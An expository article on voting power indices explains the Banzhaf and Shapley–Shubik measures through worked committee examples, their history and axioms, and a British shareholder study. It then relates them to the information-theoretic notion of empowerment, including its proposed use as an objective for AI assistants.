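# Voting power indices and empowerment: measuring one person's influence on a collective decision

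## What voting power and empowerment measure

Voting power is the influence that a voting rule gives one member over a collective decision. Lawyers, mathematicians and political scientists have tried to measure it, mostly for bodies whose members cast unequal numbers of votes, such as the US Electoral College or the Council of the European Union. Since 2005 some researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have used a related quantity, empowerment, to measure how much an agent's actions can change what happens afterwards. A few of them propose that AI systems should work to keep people's empowerment, or something close to it, high.

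Voting power needs its own measure because a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) illustrates this with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can together, since even the two smallest hold 52 per cent. All three therefore have the same power, although the largest has more than three times the votes of the smallest.

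### Winning coalitions, weights and quotas

The council's members are A, B and C. A coalition is any set of voters, whether or not they have an agreement, and a winning coalition is one that can pass a proposal if all its members vote yes. The council has four winning coalitions: AB, AC, BC and ABC. In the theory of voting power, a list like this is the voting rule. The list must meet some modest conditions (a proposal with no supporters fails, one with unanimous support passes, and an extra supporter never turns a win into a loss), but it doesn't include the number of votes each member holds.

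Weighted voting is a shorthand for such a list. Each member gets a weight, and a coalition wins if its weights add up to at least a fixed quota. Theorists write the quota first and the weights after it, so the council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15]. Napel points out that [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1] produce the same winning coalitions, so they are the same rule. The second version shows more plainly that the three members have equal votes and any two of them can win.

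A large change in weights can therefore leave everyone's power unchanged, and a small one can give a single member all of it. The smallest member could sell 13 of those 15 percentage points to the other two and lose no influence, as long as neither buyer reached half. If the largest member bought just 3 points, that member would hold 51 per cent and the other two would have no influence.

Some voting rules that are stated without weights are equivalent to weighted rules. A resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Leaving abstentions aside, this is the same as giving each permanent member 7 votes and each of the other ten members 1 vote, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members together have 35 votes, so they need four more supporters, which makes nine. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen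 members have only 38 votes. Other rules can't be expressed as one set of weights and a quota. Napel's examples include US federal lawmaking, with its House, Senate and president, and the qualified majority rule in the Council of the EU. A measure of power that covers these cases has to start from the winning coalitions instead of weights.

The usual starting point is the pivotal voter, whose vote changes the outcome given how all the others vote. In the council, B and C can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order. A's vote changes the outcome only in the two cases where B and C disagree. The same holds for B and C, so each member is pivotal in two cases out of four.

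This count gives all four cases equal weight, though they are rarely equally likely in real councils. If B and C belong to the same party and always vote together, A never decides anything. Voting theorists deliberately leave out such facts when they measure a priori voting power, which is the power a rule gives a member before anyone knows the members' preferences or alliances. Napel concedes that this measure may help little in predicting a particular vote. It is useful for comparing the roles a rule assigns, seeing who gains from a change of rule, and designing new rules.

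### One measure, invented several times

A voter's share of the votes can differ from their share of the influence, a problem that a politician raised long before mathematicians studied it. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) begins its history with Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution. Martin objected to giving states seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to their population. Virginia was to have ten seats and Delaware one, and Martin argued that Virginia would have more than ten times Delaware's influence because its delegates would act as a single body.

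Martin supported this with a count in *Genuine Information V* (1788). The House was to have 65 members, so a measure needed 33 votes. For Delaware to win with exactly four other states, those states had to bring 32 votes. Only Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, joined by either New York or Maryland, could do that, which gave Delaware two ways to win. Martin counted 64 such ways for Virginia (the seat numbers allow 69) and concluded that its chance of carrying a measure was thirty-two times Delaware's.

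Martin's principle was right, but he was wrong about this case. Groups of exactly five states are a small part of all the possible line-ups, and Felsenthal and Machover report that across all line-ups the power of the thirteen blocs would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats. Miller observes in *Martin Voting Power Index* that there was a better complaint to make about the individual delegates. Each of the ten Virginians would have had more than two and a half times the power of the lone delegate from Delaware, because a delegate who tips a delegation of ten moves ten votes at once.

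Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first proper measure in 1946, while thinking about the new United Nations and how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. He supposed that all the other voters vote at random, and defined a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He also stated, without proof, that this equals half the probability of being pivotal. This is true in the council. A loses only when both B and C oppose A, which happens one time in four, so A is on the winning side three times in four. That exceeds one half by a quarter, which is half of A's chance of being pivotal, one half.

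Felsenthal and Machover found that the mainstream literature barely mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s, and that readers credited two Americans, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, with inventing the study of voting power. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, warned that the mathematics of a voting system can conceal a bias that its designers never intended. Their index is based on voters joining in support of a proposal one after another. Each voter's score is the share of all possible orderings in which that voter brings the yes votes up to the quota.

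The index came out of game theory, where the standard problem is how cooperating players might divide their winnings. Felsenthal and Machover think this did lasting damage, because it led people to treat power as an expected share of a fixed prize. A party bargaining for cabinet seats may well see power that way. But when a council votes on a road or a treaty, the result affects everybody, and the members who voted for it have nothing to divide. A member's power is then influence over whether the proposal passes, which is what Penrose had measured.

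John Banzhaf, a lawyer, took up the question of influence in 1965 without knowing Penrose's work. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's, as nearly as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to show that weighted voting was a poor way to meet that standard. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) used the settled definition, which measures a person's voting power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that person could change the outcome by switching sides while everyone else's vote stayed the same.

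Some critics objected that such combinations are rare. Banzhaf replied that engineers also measure a rope's strength at its breaking point. He also distinguished the power inherent in the rules from the power a person happens to have. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state happens to have little power, but that is not the electoral system's fault.

The political scientist Douglas Rae arrived at essentially the same quantity in 1969, and the sociologist James Coleman did so again in 1971, apparently unaware of Banzhaf. Rae wanted to know which majority rule would let an average member get their way most often, while Coleman was interested in a member's ability to block or start collective action. All three reached the probability of being pivotal from different questions, which is some evidence that it is a natural measure of influence. But they all assumed that every combination of votes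 is equally likely, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices have been the dominant measures since. Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that the Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley–Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

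### Bits, channel capacity and empowerment

Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Deciding among four takes two bits, among eight takes three, and among N takes log₂ N.

A light switch is in one room, a lamp is in the next, and an observer can see only the lamp. Somebody sets the switch up or down with equal probability. The observer gains one bit of information about the switch's position if the switch works, because the lamp reveals which way it was set, and zero bits if the switch is disconnected.

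The amount also depends on how people use the switch. If they always leave it up, the observer learns nothing new from the lamp, even if the wiring works. Information theorists call the amount learned under a particular pattern of use the mutual information between switch and lamp. The channel capacity is the largest amount that any pattern of use could achieve. Capacity therefore depends on the wiring and not on people's habits, much as a priori voting power depends on the voting rule and not on the members' politics. A working switch has a capacity of one bit and a disconnected one has none. A switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes almost half the capacity.

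Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied this to an agent acting in the world. The agent's possible sequences of actions replace the switch, what it senses some steps later replaces the lamp, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them. Later work often uses the state of the world instead of what the agent senses. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment ranges from zero bits for an agent whose actions do nothing to log₂ N bits for one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will.

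Channel capacity avoids two problems that Klyubin and colleagues saw with counting the available actions: different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results. A panel of four buttons, two for on and two for off, gives no more control over a lamp than a single switch does.

Empowerment was proposed as a general-purpose drive. The idea was that sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each keeps more options open. An agent that seeks empowerment would then have a sensible motive in almost any surroundings, without a designer writing a new goal for each task.

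### Empowerment as an objective for AI

A robot can measure someone else's empowerment as well as its own. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. To follow these laws, a robot has to know what "harm" means, which people themselves dispute in court. Salge and Polani proposed that the robot instead choose actions that raise the empowerment of the human next to it, which it can compute from a model of how actions lead to consequences.

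In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can safely block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then reach more of the room. It falls when the robot stands so close that it gets in the person's way. The robot is given no information about where the person wants to go, or whether they want to go anywhere. The simulation was a proof of principle in a very simple world, and Salge and Polani said they did not consider the method a complete account of ethical behaviour.

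The main attraction is still that the robot need not know what the person wants. An AI system that instead works out a person's goals and pursues them can go wrong if its guess is wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that such guesses will always be unreliable, because people's preferences change and observers cannot determine them from behaviour. Their AI system neither knows nor estimates anyone's actual goals, but it does need a model of how a person would act under different possible goals, so it still relies on assumptions about people.

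Heitzig and Potham (2026) also criticize the original form of empowerment. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they object that channel capacity has no clear connection to attaining goals, and replace it with a measure of how many possible goals a person could reach. The objection is reasonable, because someone in a room with twenty working light switches has twenty bits of control over the lamps but may be unable to open the door.

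Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that gives them broad influence over things they do not care about, even when another would let them attain every goal they might have. They do not claim that the goal-based measure is a safe objective by itself either.

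### What the two measures share, and where they differ

Voting power and empowerment are both based on imagining that one person's choice varies while everything else stays the same, and seeing what changes. In the council, A's vote decides the result when B and C disagree and has no effect when they agree. Neither measure depends on what A will actually do. Banzhaf counts the combinations of votes in which A could change the result. Salge and Polani stress that empowerment also concerns potential actions, so an agent may value the option of jumping off a cliff without ever taking it.

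Voting power and empowerment differ in what counts as a change. Voting power counts only changes to the yes-or-no outcome specified by the voting rule. Empowerment counts changes to the whole later state of the world, or to as much of it as somebody has chosen to describe. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does not if only the visible page counts, but it does if the feeling in the hands counts too. Similarly, a council member whose vote can never affect a decision has zero voting power, but has some empowerment if the description of the world includes the meeting's minutes, which record each vote.

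Measures of voting power are probabilities or shares, so no voter can score above one. Empowerment is measured in bits and has no such limit, because it grows with the number of distinguishable states an agent can bring about.

Voting theory and empowerment also treat other people differently. In voting theory, one checks for each combination of the other members' votes whether the remaining vote matters. In the empowerment calculation, other people's behaviour is part of what connects the agent's action to the outcome, and it acts as noise if the agent cannot predict it. A voter who does not know how the rest will vote is therefore like someone with a faulty switch, which does not carry half a bit just because it works half the time.

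## Calculating the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, and choosing between them

### A committee of five

A committee has five members. A casts three votes, and B, C, D and E cast one each. A proposal passes with at least four of the seven votes, a rule written as [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1].

To calculate A's Banzhaf measure, we count how many of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways the other four can vote leave the outcome up to A. If all four vote no, A's three votes aren't enough to pass the proposal. If all four vote yes, they have the four votes needed to pass it without A. In the other 14 cases, one, two or three of them vote yes, and the proposal passes exactly when A supports it. A is therefore pivotal in 14 of the 16 cases, so β = 14/16 = 0.875.

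B's single vote matters only when the other four members cast exactly three yes votes between them. This happens when A votes yes and C, D and E vote no, or when A votes no and C, D and E all vote yes. So β = 2/16 = 0.125 for B, and the same for C, D and E. The five measures add up to 1.375, and dividing each by that total gives the Banzhaf index, 0.636 for A and 0.091 for each of the others.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the members join in support of the proposal one at a time, in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total to four or more. A is pivotal when joining second, third or fourth. If A joins first, the total is only three, and if A joins last, the other four members have already passed the proposal. A is equally likely to have any of the five places, so A's index is 3/5 = 0.6. B is pivotal in 12 of the 120 orders (six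 with A first and B second, and six with C, D and E in the first three places and B fourth), so B's index is 12/120 = 0.1.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf measure (β) | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.429 | 0.875 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
| B, C, D, E (each) | 1 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 1 |

A has 43 per cent of the votes but roughly 60 per cent of the power on either index, because A needs just one of the four small members to win, while a small member needs either A or all three of the other small members.

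The two indices are only a few points apart here, and neither is consistently higher for large members. In Napel's example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the largest member gets 0.44 on the Banzhaf index and 0.45 on the Shapley–Shubik index, whereas A's Banzhaf index is the higher of the two. The two indices rank members in the same order under any weighted rule. Their rankings can differ only under rules that no set of weights can express, and Napel describes even these cases as rare. In one of them, a proposal needs two of the four votes in one chamber and three of the five in another, where one member has two votes and three members have one. Members of the first chamber have a higher Banzhaf measure than the one-vote members of the second, but a lower Shapley–Shubik index.

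### The two formulas

Let N be the set of all members, n their number, and S any group of members that leaves out member i. Let v(S) equal 1 if the members of S can pass a proposal by themselves and 0 if they can't. Then i's Banzhaf measure is

βᵢ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

and i's Shapley–Shubik index is

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Both sums run over every group S that excludes i. The square bracket equals 1 when S fails on its own but succeeds when i joins, and 0 otherwise, so only groups for which i is pivotal contribute. In the Banzhaf formula, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of groups that exclude i (16 in the committee). In the Shapley–Shubik formula, s is the number of members in S, and n! is the number of orderings of n people. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of S come first, i comes next and everybody else follows.

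Both formulas count the same pivotal cases but weight them differently. In a committee of five, the Banzhaf formula gives every group of other members a weight of 1/16. The Shapley–Shubik formula gives a weight of 1/5 to the empty group and the group of all four others, 1/20 to a group of one or three, and 1/30 to a group of two. With these weights, A's 14 pivotal cases add up to 4/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 0.6, as before.

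The Banzhaf measure gives every group the same weight, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives every group size the same total weight. There are many more groups of middling size than very small or very large ones, so each middling group gets little weight in the Shapley–Shubik index. The gap between the measures widens as the body grows. With eight members, the empty group has a weight of 1/8 in the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/128 in the Banzhaf measure.

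In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide for people who use such indices to attribute a machine-learning model's output to its inputs, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) plot these weights for eight players. Their introduction mistakenly describes the Banzhaf index as a generalisation of the Shapley–Shubik index to unequal voting rights. Both formulas cover unequal votes, and neither is a special case of the other.

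The sociologist James Coleman objected to the Shapley–Shubik weights. He saw no reason why a member's ability to turn a losing group into a winning one should count most in very small and very large groups.

### Why only one set of scores adds up to one

In every ordering of the members, exactly one person, the pivotal member, brings the total up to the quota. The Shapley–Shubik shares therefore add up to one under any rule.

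A combination of votes can have several pivotal members or none. The five committee members can vote in 32 ways. Nobody is pivotal in the two where they all agree. A alone is pivotal in 20, and A and one small member are both pivotal in eight. In the last two, A votes the opposite way from all four small members, and each of them is pivotal but A is not. The average is 44/32 = 1.375 pivotal members per combination, which is the sum of the members' Banzhaf measures.

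Rescaling that total to one loses some useful information. A's 0.875 is a probability, and *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) shows that it also has a cash value, whereas A's rescaled score of 0.636 is neither a probability nor a price. Suppose a firm will gain £1 million if the committee passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and the firm knows nothing about the members' views. Its expected gain is zero, since half of all combinations of votes pass the proposal. If the firm could buy A's vote and cast it in favour, the proposal would pass in 15 cases out of 16, and the expected gain would be £875,000, which is the most the firm should pay. By the same reasoning, B's vote is worth up to £125,000.

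Rescaled scores also mislead when comparing different rules. Under unanimity, each of three voters is pivotal only if the other two vote yes, so β = 1/4. Under simple majority, β = 1/2. Each voter has twice as much influence under majority rule, but the Banzhaf index is 1/3 in both cases. Similarly, Ireland's Banzhaf index in the EU's Council of Ministers rose when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that all ten existing members lost power, with Ireland losing less than most.

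The raw measure has its own limitation, because adding several members' measures does not give their joint power. In the Council of 1958, France and Germany each had a measure of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, which sum to 0.8125. If the three had always voted as a bloc, the bloc's measure would have been 0.75.

The Banzhaf measure also combines two abilities that Coleman measured separately. The power to prevent action is the probability of being pivotal given that a proposal passes, and the power to initiate action is the probability of being pivotal given that it fails. Under unanimity among three voters, each member's power to prevent action is 1, because anyone can block a proposal that would otherwise pass. Each member's power to initiate action is only 1/7, because that member casts the only no vote in just one of the seven failing combinations. The Banzhaf measure of 1/4 is the harmonic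 mean of these two numbers.

### Larger bodies

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical because each extra member doubles the work. A computer can easily handle the committee's 16 combinations, or the 67 million that face each member of a 27-member council. In the US Electoral College, where the blocs are the 50 states and the District of Columbia, each bloc faces about a quadrillion.

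The generating function method avoids listing the combinations. Each member with w votes contributes a factor (1 + xʷ), where the 1 stands for a no vote and xʷ for a yes. Multiplying the factors of A's four colleagues gives

(1 + x)⁴ = 1 + 4x + 6x² + 4x³ + x⁴

The coefficient of each power of x is the number of ways the four can cast that many yes votes. A is pivotal when they cast one, two or three yes votes, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. For B, the colleagues' factors are (1 + x³)(1 + x)³. The coefficient of x³ in this product is 2, so B is pivotal in 2 cases.

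The number of additions is roughly the number of members times the total number of votes. For the Electoral College that is 51 × 538, or about 27,000. The Shapley–Shubik index takes more work because it also requires recording how many members make up each total. The method saves effort only when many combinations share the same total, as they do when the weights are small whole numbers. If the weights are shareholdings measured to several decimal places, almost every combination has its own total.

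In 1962, Mann and Shapley became the first to apply generating functions to the Electoral College. They had previously used random sampling, which means drawing combinations (or orderings, for the Shapley–Shubik index) at random and counting how often a member is pivotal. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however many members there are. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

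A company may have thousands of shareholders, and researchers usually know the holdings of only the largest few. They often treat the rest as an "ocean" of infinitely small holdings. If each small holder votes by coin flip, the ocean splits almost exactly in half, so researchers can subtract half its weight from the quota and calculate the Banzhaf measure for the large holders alone.

### What the axioms settle

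Mathematicians have tried to choose between the indices by listing properties that any sensible measure should have, called axioms, and proving that only one measure has them all. The Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure share three axioms. The first is that a member's score does not depend on how the members are labelled. The second is that a member who can never affect the outcome scores zero. The third, called transfer, is that if two different rules gain the same new winning coalition, each member's score changes by the same amount under both.

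Dubey proved in 1975 that, with the added requirement that scores always sum to one, the Shapley–Shubik index is the only measure left. Dubey and Shapley, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, singled out the Banzhaf measure by requiring instead that the scores sum to the total number of pivotal cases divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Napel admits that this condition is artificial, and it is hard to imagine anyone adopting it without already having the Banzhaf measure in mind. But requiring a total of one is also a substantial assumption, because it means that no voting rule can give everybody more power than another rule does.

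*Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) made the disagreement easier to see by using more transparent axioms, only one of which differs between the two indices. Under the Shapley–Shubik version of that axiom, when a coalition that could only just win loses the right to win, its members' total loss of power must equal everyone else's total gain.

Suppose the five-member committee changes its rules so that A and B can no longer pass a proposal by themselves. On the Shapley–Shubik index, A and B each lose 1/20 and C, D and E each gain 1/30, so the total loss and the total gain are both 1/10. On the Banzhaf measure, A and B each lose one pivotal case out of 16, and C, D and E each gain one because any of them can now supply the vote that A and B lack, so the total rises by 1/16. Whether this increase is a defect depends on whether one thinks of power as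 something a group divides among its members.

In *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, Einy and Haimanko (2011) weakened the assumption further, requiring only that if a change of rule gives one member more power, some other member must lose some. Together with standard axioms, this singles out the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf measure violates this requirement when three voters switch from unanimity to majority rule, because each voter's power rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

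The game theorist Alvin Roth derived the Shapley–Shubik index from attitudes to risk. As Einy and Haimanko describe it, his axiom applies to someone who would be equally happy to be one of three veto-holders or to have a one-in-three chance of being dictator. Each veto-holder's Banzhaf measure is 1/4, so someone who cared only about the probability of being pivotal would prefer the one-in-three chance of being dictator.

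*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) derives the index from three axioms. The central one links a player's power to their average power in the smaller games that remain when one player drops out. Such proofs can't settle the choice of index for someone who doubts its distinctive axiom, but they show that the dispute is about whether the power of a whole group can grow.

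### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover think the dispute goes on because people confuse influence over whether a proposal passes (I-power) with an expected share of a fixed prize (P-power).

The notion of power as influence assumes that members vote according to their opinion of the proposal, whatever the voting rule. The prize notion assumes that they want above all to be on the winning side and bargain for a good share before the vote. Such bargaining requires binding agreements, so this notion does not fit a secret ballot, where nobody can check that the others kept their word. Coleman allowed that it might fit a party convention where the winning candidate will reward supporting delegations, but he considered such cases unusual.

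Felsenthal and Machover accept the Banzhaf measure as the only serious candidate for measuring influence and the Shapley–Shubik index as the best candidate for measuring a share of the prize, though they doubt that the idea of a prize share is coherent. Game theory has no convincing general account of how three or more people bargain, and Shapley got around this by assuming what the results of bargaining should look like. In *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, Laruelle and Valenciano similarly object that Shapley and Shubik turned a voting rule into "a game where there were no players", because a list of winning coalitions contains no people with aims who could bargain.

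Napel shows that the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence. Suppose the committee is setting a budget, each member has a preferred figure, and every order of the five figures from lowest to highest is equally likely. The committee settles on the figure preferred by the member who holds the middle vote, the fourth of the seven, because a majority would reject any move away from it. A holds that vote when A's preferred figure is the second, third or fourth lowest, which happens 60 per cent of the time. A's Shapley–Shubik index of 0.6 is therefore the probability that A gets exactly the budget A wants, even though there is no prize to divide. This weakens Felsenthal and Machover's pairing of one index with each notion of power. It doesn't support using the Shapley–Shubik index where members can only accept or reject a proposal that somebody else has written.

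Napel considers arguments over which index is better mostly futile. He cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who likened such measures to road, topographic and political maps of the same place. Napel recommends the Banzhaf measure for yes-or-no proposals from an outsider who can't or won't adapt them to the voters, and the Shapley–Shubik index for proposals that the voting body itself shapes along some scale, such as the budget.

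For committees that mainly divide money, Napel prefers a third tool, the nucleolus, which is the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition. In the five-member committee it gives A three sevenths of the money and each small member one seventh, since any coalition that could win then holds at least four sevenths. A's share of the money equals A's share of the votes and is well below A's score on either index. So even someone who thinks of power as a prize has a reason to doubt the Shapley–Shubik figure of 0.6.

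### A test on British shareholders

Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, compared the indices with outside evidence about who has power in shareholder voting, where a large minority holder often controls a company in practice. Leech used 1985 and 1986 ownership records for 444 large British companies, none with a majority shareholder, and assumed that a simple majority decided votes.

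The benchmark came from Berle and Means's case studies of American corporations in the 1920s, which put the threshold for working control at around 20 per cent of the votes, and from the London Stock Exchange's rules, which set it at 30 per cent. Leech concluded that a good index for the largest shareholder should almost always be close to 1 when they hold over 30 per cent, often at 20 to 30 per cent, sometimes at 15 to 20 per cent, and almost never below 15 per cent.

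| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik index above 0.95 | Banzhaf index above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 2–3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 11–14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 4–10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges come from assuming either that as few people as possible owned the holdings too small to appear in the records, or that these were split into a very large number of tiny holdings. Under both assumptions, the Shapley–Shubik index was at most 0.42 for every holder with 20 to 30 per cent.

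Sun Life shows why the indices can differ so much. Its largest shareholder had 22.2 per cent of the votes and the next largest had 3.5 per cent. If everyone else votes by flipping a coin, the other 78 per cent divide almost evenly, with about 39 per cent on each side. The largest holder then decides the outcome unless the others split more unevenly than 50 to 28, which almost never happens with such small holdings, so the Banzhaf index is 0.98. In a random ordering of shareholders, the largest holder is pivotal only if the holdings ahead of them total between 28 and 50 per cent. That range covers 22 of the other 78 percentage points, so the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.28.

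In Liberty, the two largest shareholders had almost exactly 22.6 per cent each, so neither could dominate. The largest holder's Banzhaf index is 0.20, far below the figure for Sun Life. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.25, almost the same as for Sun Life.

Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as an empirical measure and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The evidence is good for shareholder voting, but it bears only on influence. Leech assumed that large shareholders could not take more than their share of the profits, so there was no prize to divide. Leech also judged the indices against expert opinion about control instead of a record of who swung which votes. Leech explains that large shareholders usually exert their power through informal contact with management, so meeting records would contain little evidence of it.

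Some of the Banzhaf figures depend heavily on the missing data. The largest shareholder in Berisford, with 5.8 per cent, has an index of 0.08 if few people owned the unrecorded shares and 0.53 if the shares were spread among a vast number of tiny holders. Leech also compared rescaled indices, which exaggerate some contrasts. If shareholders vote by coin flip, each of Liberty's two big holders is pivotal about half the time, so the raw measure is near 0.5, while the rescaled index is 0.20. The raw measure for Sun Life is close to 1, so the contrast with Liberty remains but is smaller.

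### Which index is closer to empowerment

The Banzhaf measure before rescaling is the one to compare with empowerment, because empowerment is much closer to influence than to a share of a prize. Empowerment is an absolute quantity, so one person can gain it without another losing any. If two people each get a working light switch for their own lamp, both gain one bit. Every voter's Banzhaf measure can also rise at once, as it does when three voters move from unanimity to majority rule. The Shapley–Shubik index can't rise for everyone, because its total is fixed at one. Empowerment also involves no bargaining and no payoff to divide.

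Straffin showed that the Shapley–Shubik index is also a probability of being pivotal, if the other voters share a common tendency to vote yes that is itself random. Someone who believed this about the other voters could use the same model to calculate a person's empowerment. But the result would still measure influence, which doesn't require the members' scores to add up to a fixed total.

The Banzhaf measure is also directly linked to empowerment. It is the probability that the proposal passes if a member votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if they vote no. These probabilities are 15/16 and 1/16 for A, and 9/16 and 7/16 for B. The two probabilities determine the voter's channel capacity in bits.

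## Calculating empowerment for the same vote

Calculating a voter's empowerment means treating the vote as the input to a channel and the committee's decision as the output. In the committee [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the chance of passing given A's vote, or given B's, is an average over the sixteen ways the other four members can vote.

The answer in bits depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the capacity calculation. If the other votes are treated as known, one finds the capacity of the channel for each of the sixteen combinations and averages the results. If they are treated as unknown, one merges the combinations into a single unreliable channel and finds its capacity. The definition of empowerment allows both methods. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, calls the first, which depends on the state of the surroundings, context-dependent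 empowerment, and the second, which ignores that state, context-free empowerment.

The two procedures give 0.875 and 0.663 bits for A, and 0.125 and 0.011 bits for B. These figures, and all later figures in bits without a named source, are original calculations.

### When the other votes are known

Suppose the other four members have already voted by a show of hands. In the 14 combinations of their votes where A is pivotal, A can still bring about either result, so A's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the other two, the result is the same whatever A does, so A's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

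The average is 0.875 bits, which equals A's Banzhaf measure β. The two are equal for any member under any yes-or-no rule. A member has one bit in the combinations where they are pivotal and none in the others, so their average is the share of combinations where they are pivotal. The rule doesn't need to use weights or treat yes and no symmetrically. For example, each member of a three-person committee that requires unanimity averages a quarter of a bit. If some combinations are likelier than others, the average is the probability of being pivotal under those odds.

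### When the other votes are unknown

Now suppose the ballot is sealed and each of the other members flips a fair coin. Their votes leave a proposal in one of three positions: it passes whatever the remaining member does, it fails whatever that member does, or it depends on that member. Let s be the probability of the first position and β the probability of the third. The proposal then passes with probability s if the member votes no and s + β if the member votes yes. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, gives the chance of passing as βp + s, where p is the probability that the member votes yes.

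Under many rules, reversing every vote reverses the result. The five-member committee has such a rule, because four of the seven votes are enough to pass a proposal and also enough to defeat it. Sure passes and sure failures are then equally likely, and their probabilities add up to 1 − β, so s = (1 − β)/2. Changing the member's vote from no to yes therefore raises the chance of passing from (1 − β)/2 to (1 + β)/2. For A, that is from 1/16 to 15/16, as before.

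The result therefore goes against the member's vote with probability (1 − β)/2, whichever way they vote. This is the faulty switch from the beginning, with an error rate of (1 − β)/2. An observer's uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability q is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin with two heads. An observer who knows the member's vote is still uncertain about the result by H((1 − β)/2). An observer who doesn't know it is uncertain by at most one bit, and by exactly one bit if the member votes yes half the time. The difference between the two is the information that passes from vote to result, and its largest value is the capacity:

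capacity = 1 − H((1 − β)/2)

| Member | β | Average bits, other votes known | Bits, other votes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (three votes) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.663 |
| B, C, D or E (one vote each) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| Any member of a committee with five equal votes | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.104 |

The last row shows a simple majority vote among five people with one vote each. A member is pivotal when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 combinations.

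Uncertainty about a coin flip falls very little when the coin is slightly biased. For a small x, H(½ − x) is about 1 − 2x²/ln 2, and putting x = β/2 gives a capacity of about β²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72β². Capacity is thus roughly proportional to the square of β when β is small, which widens the gap between strong and weak members. A is seven times as likely as B to be pivotal, but has 59 times as much empowerment in bits when the other votes are unknown. Squaring alone would make it 49 times, and the rest comes from the higher powers of β, which matter for a member as strong as A.

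The wider gap is doubtful evidence about influence. At B's rate of 0.011 bits per vote, it would take about 88 votes for the results to carry one bit of information about how B voted. B can expect to be pivotal in 11 of those votes, but nobody could tell from the results which 11.

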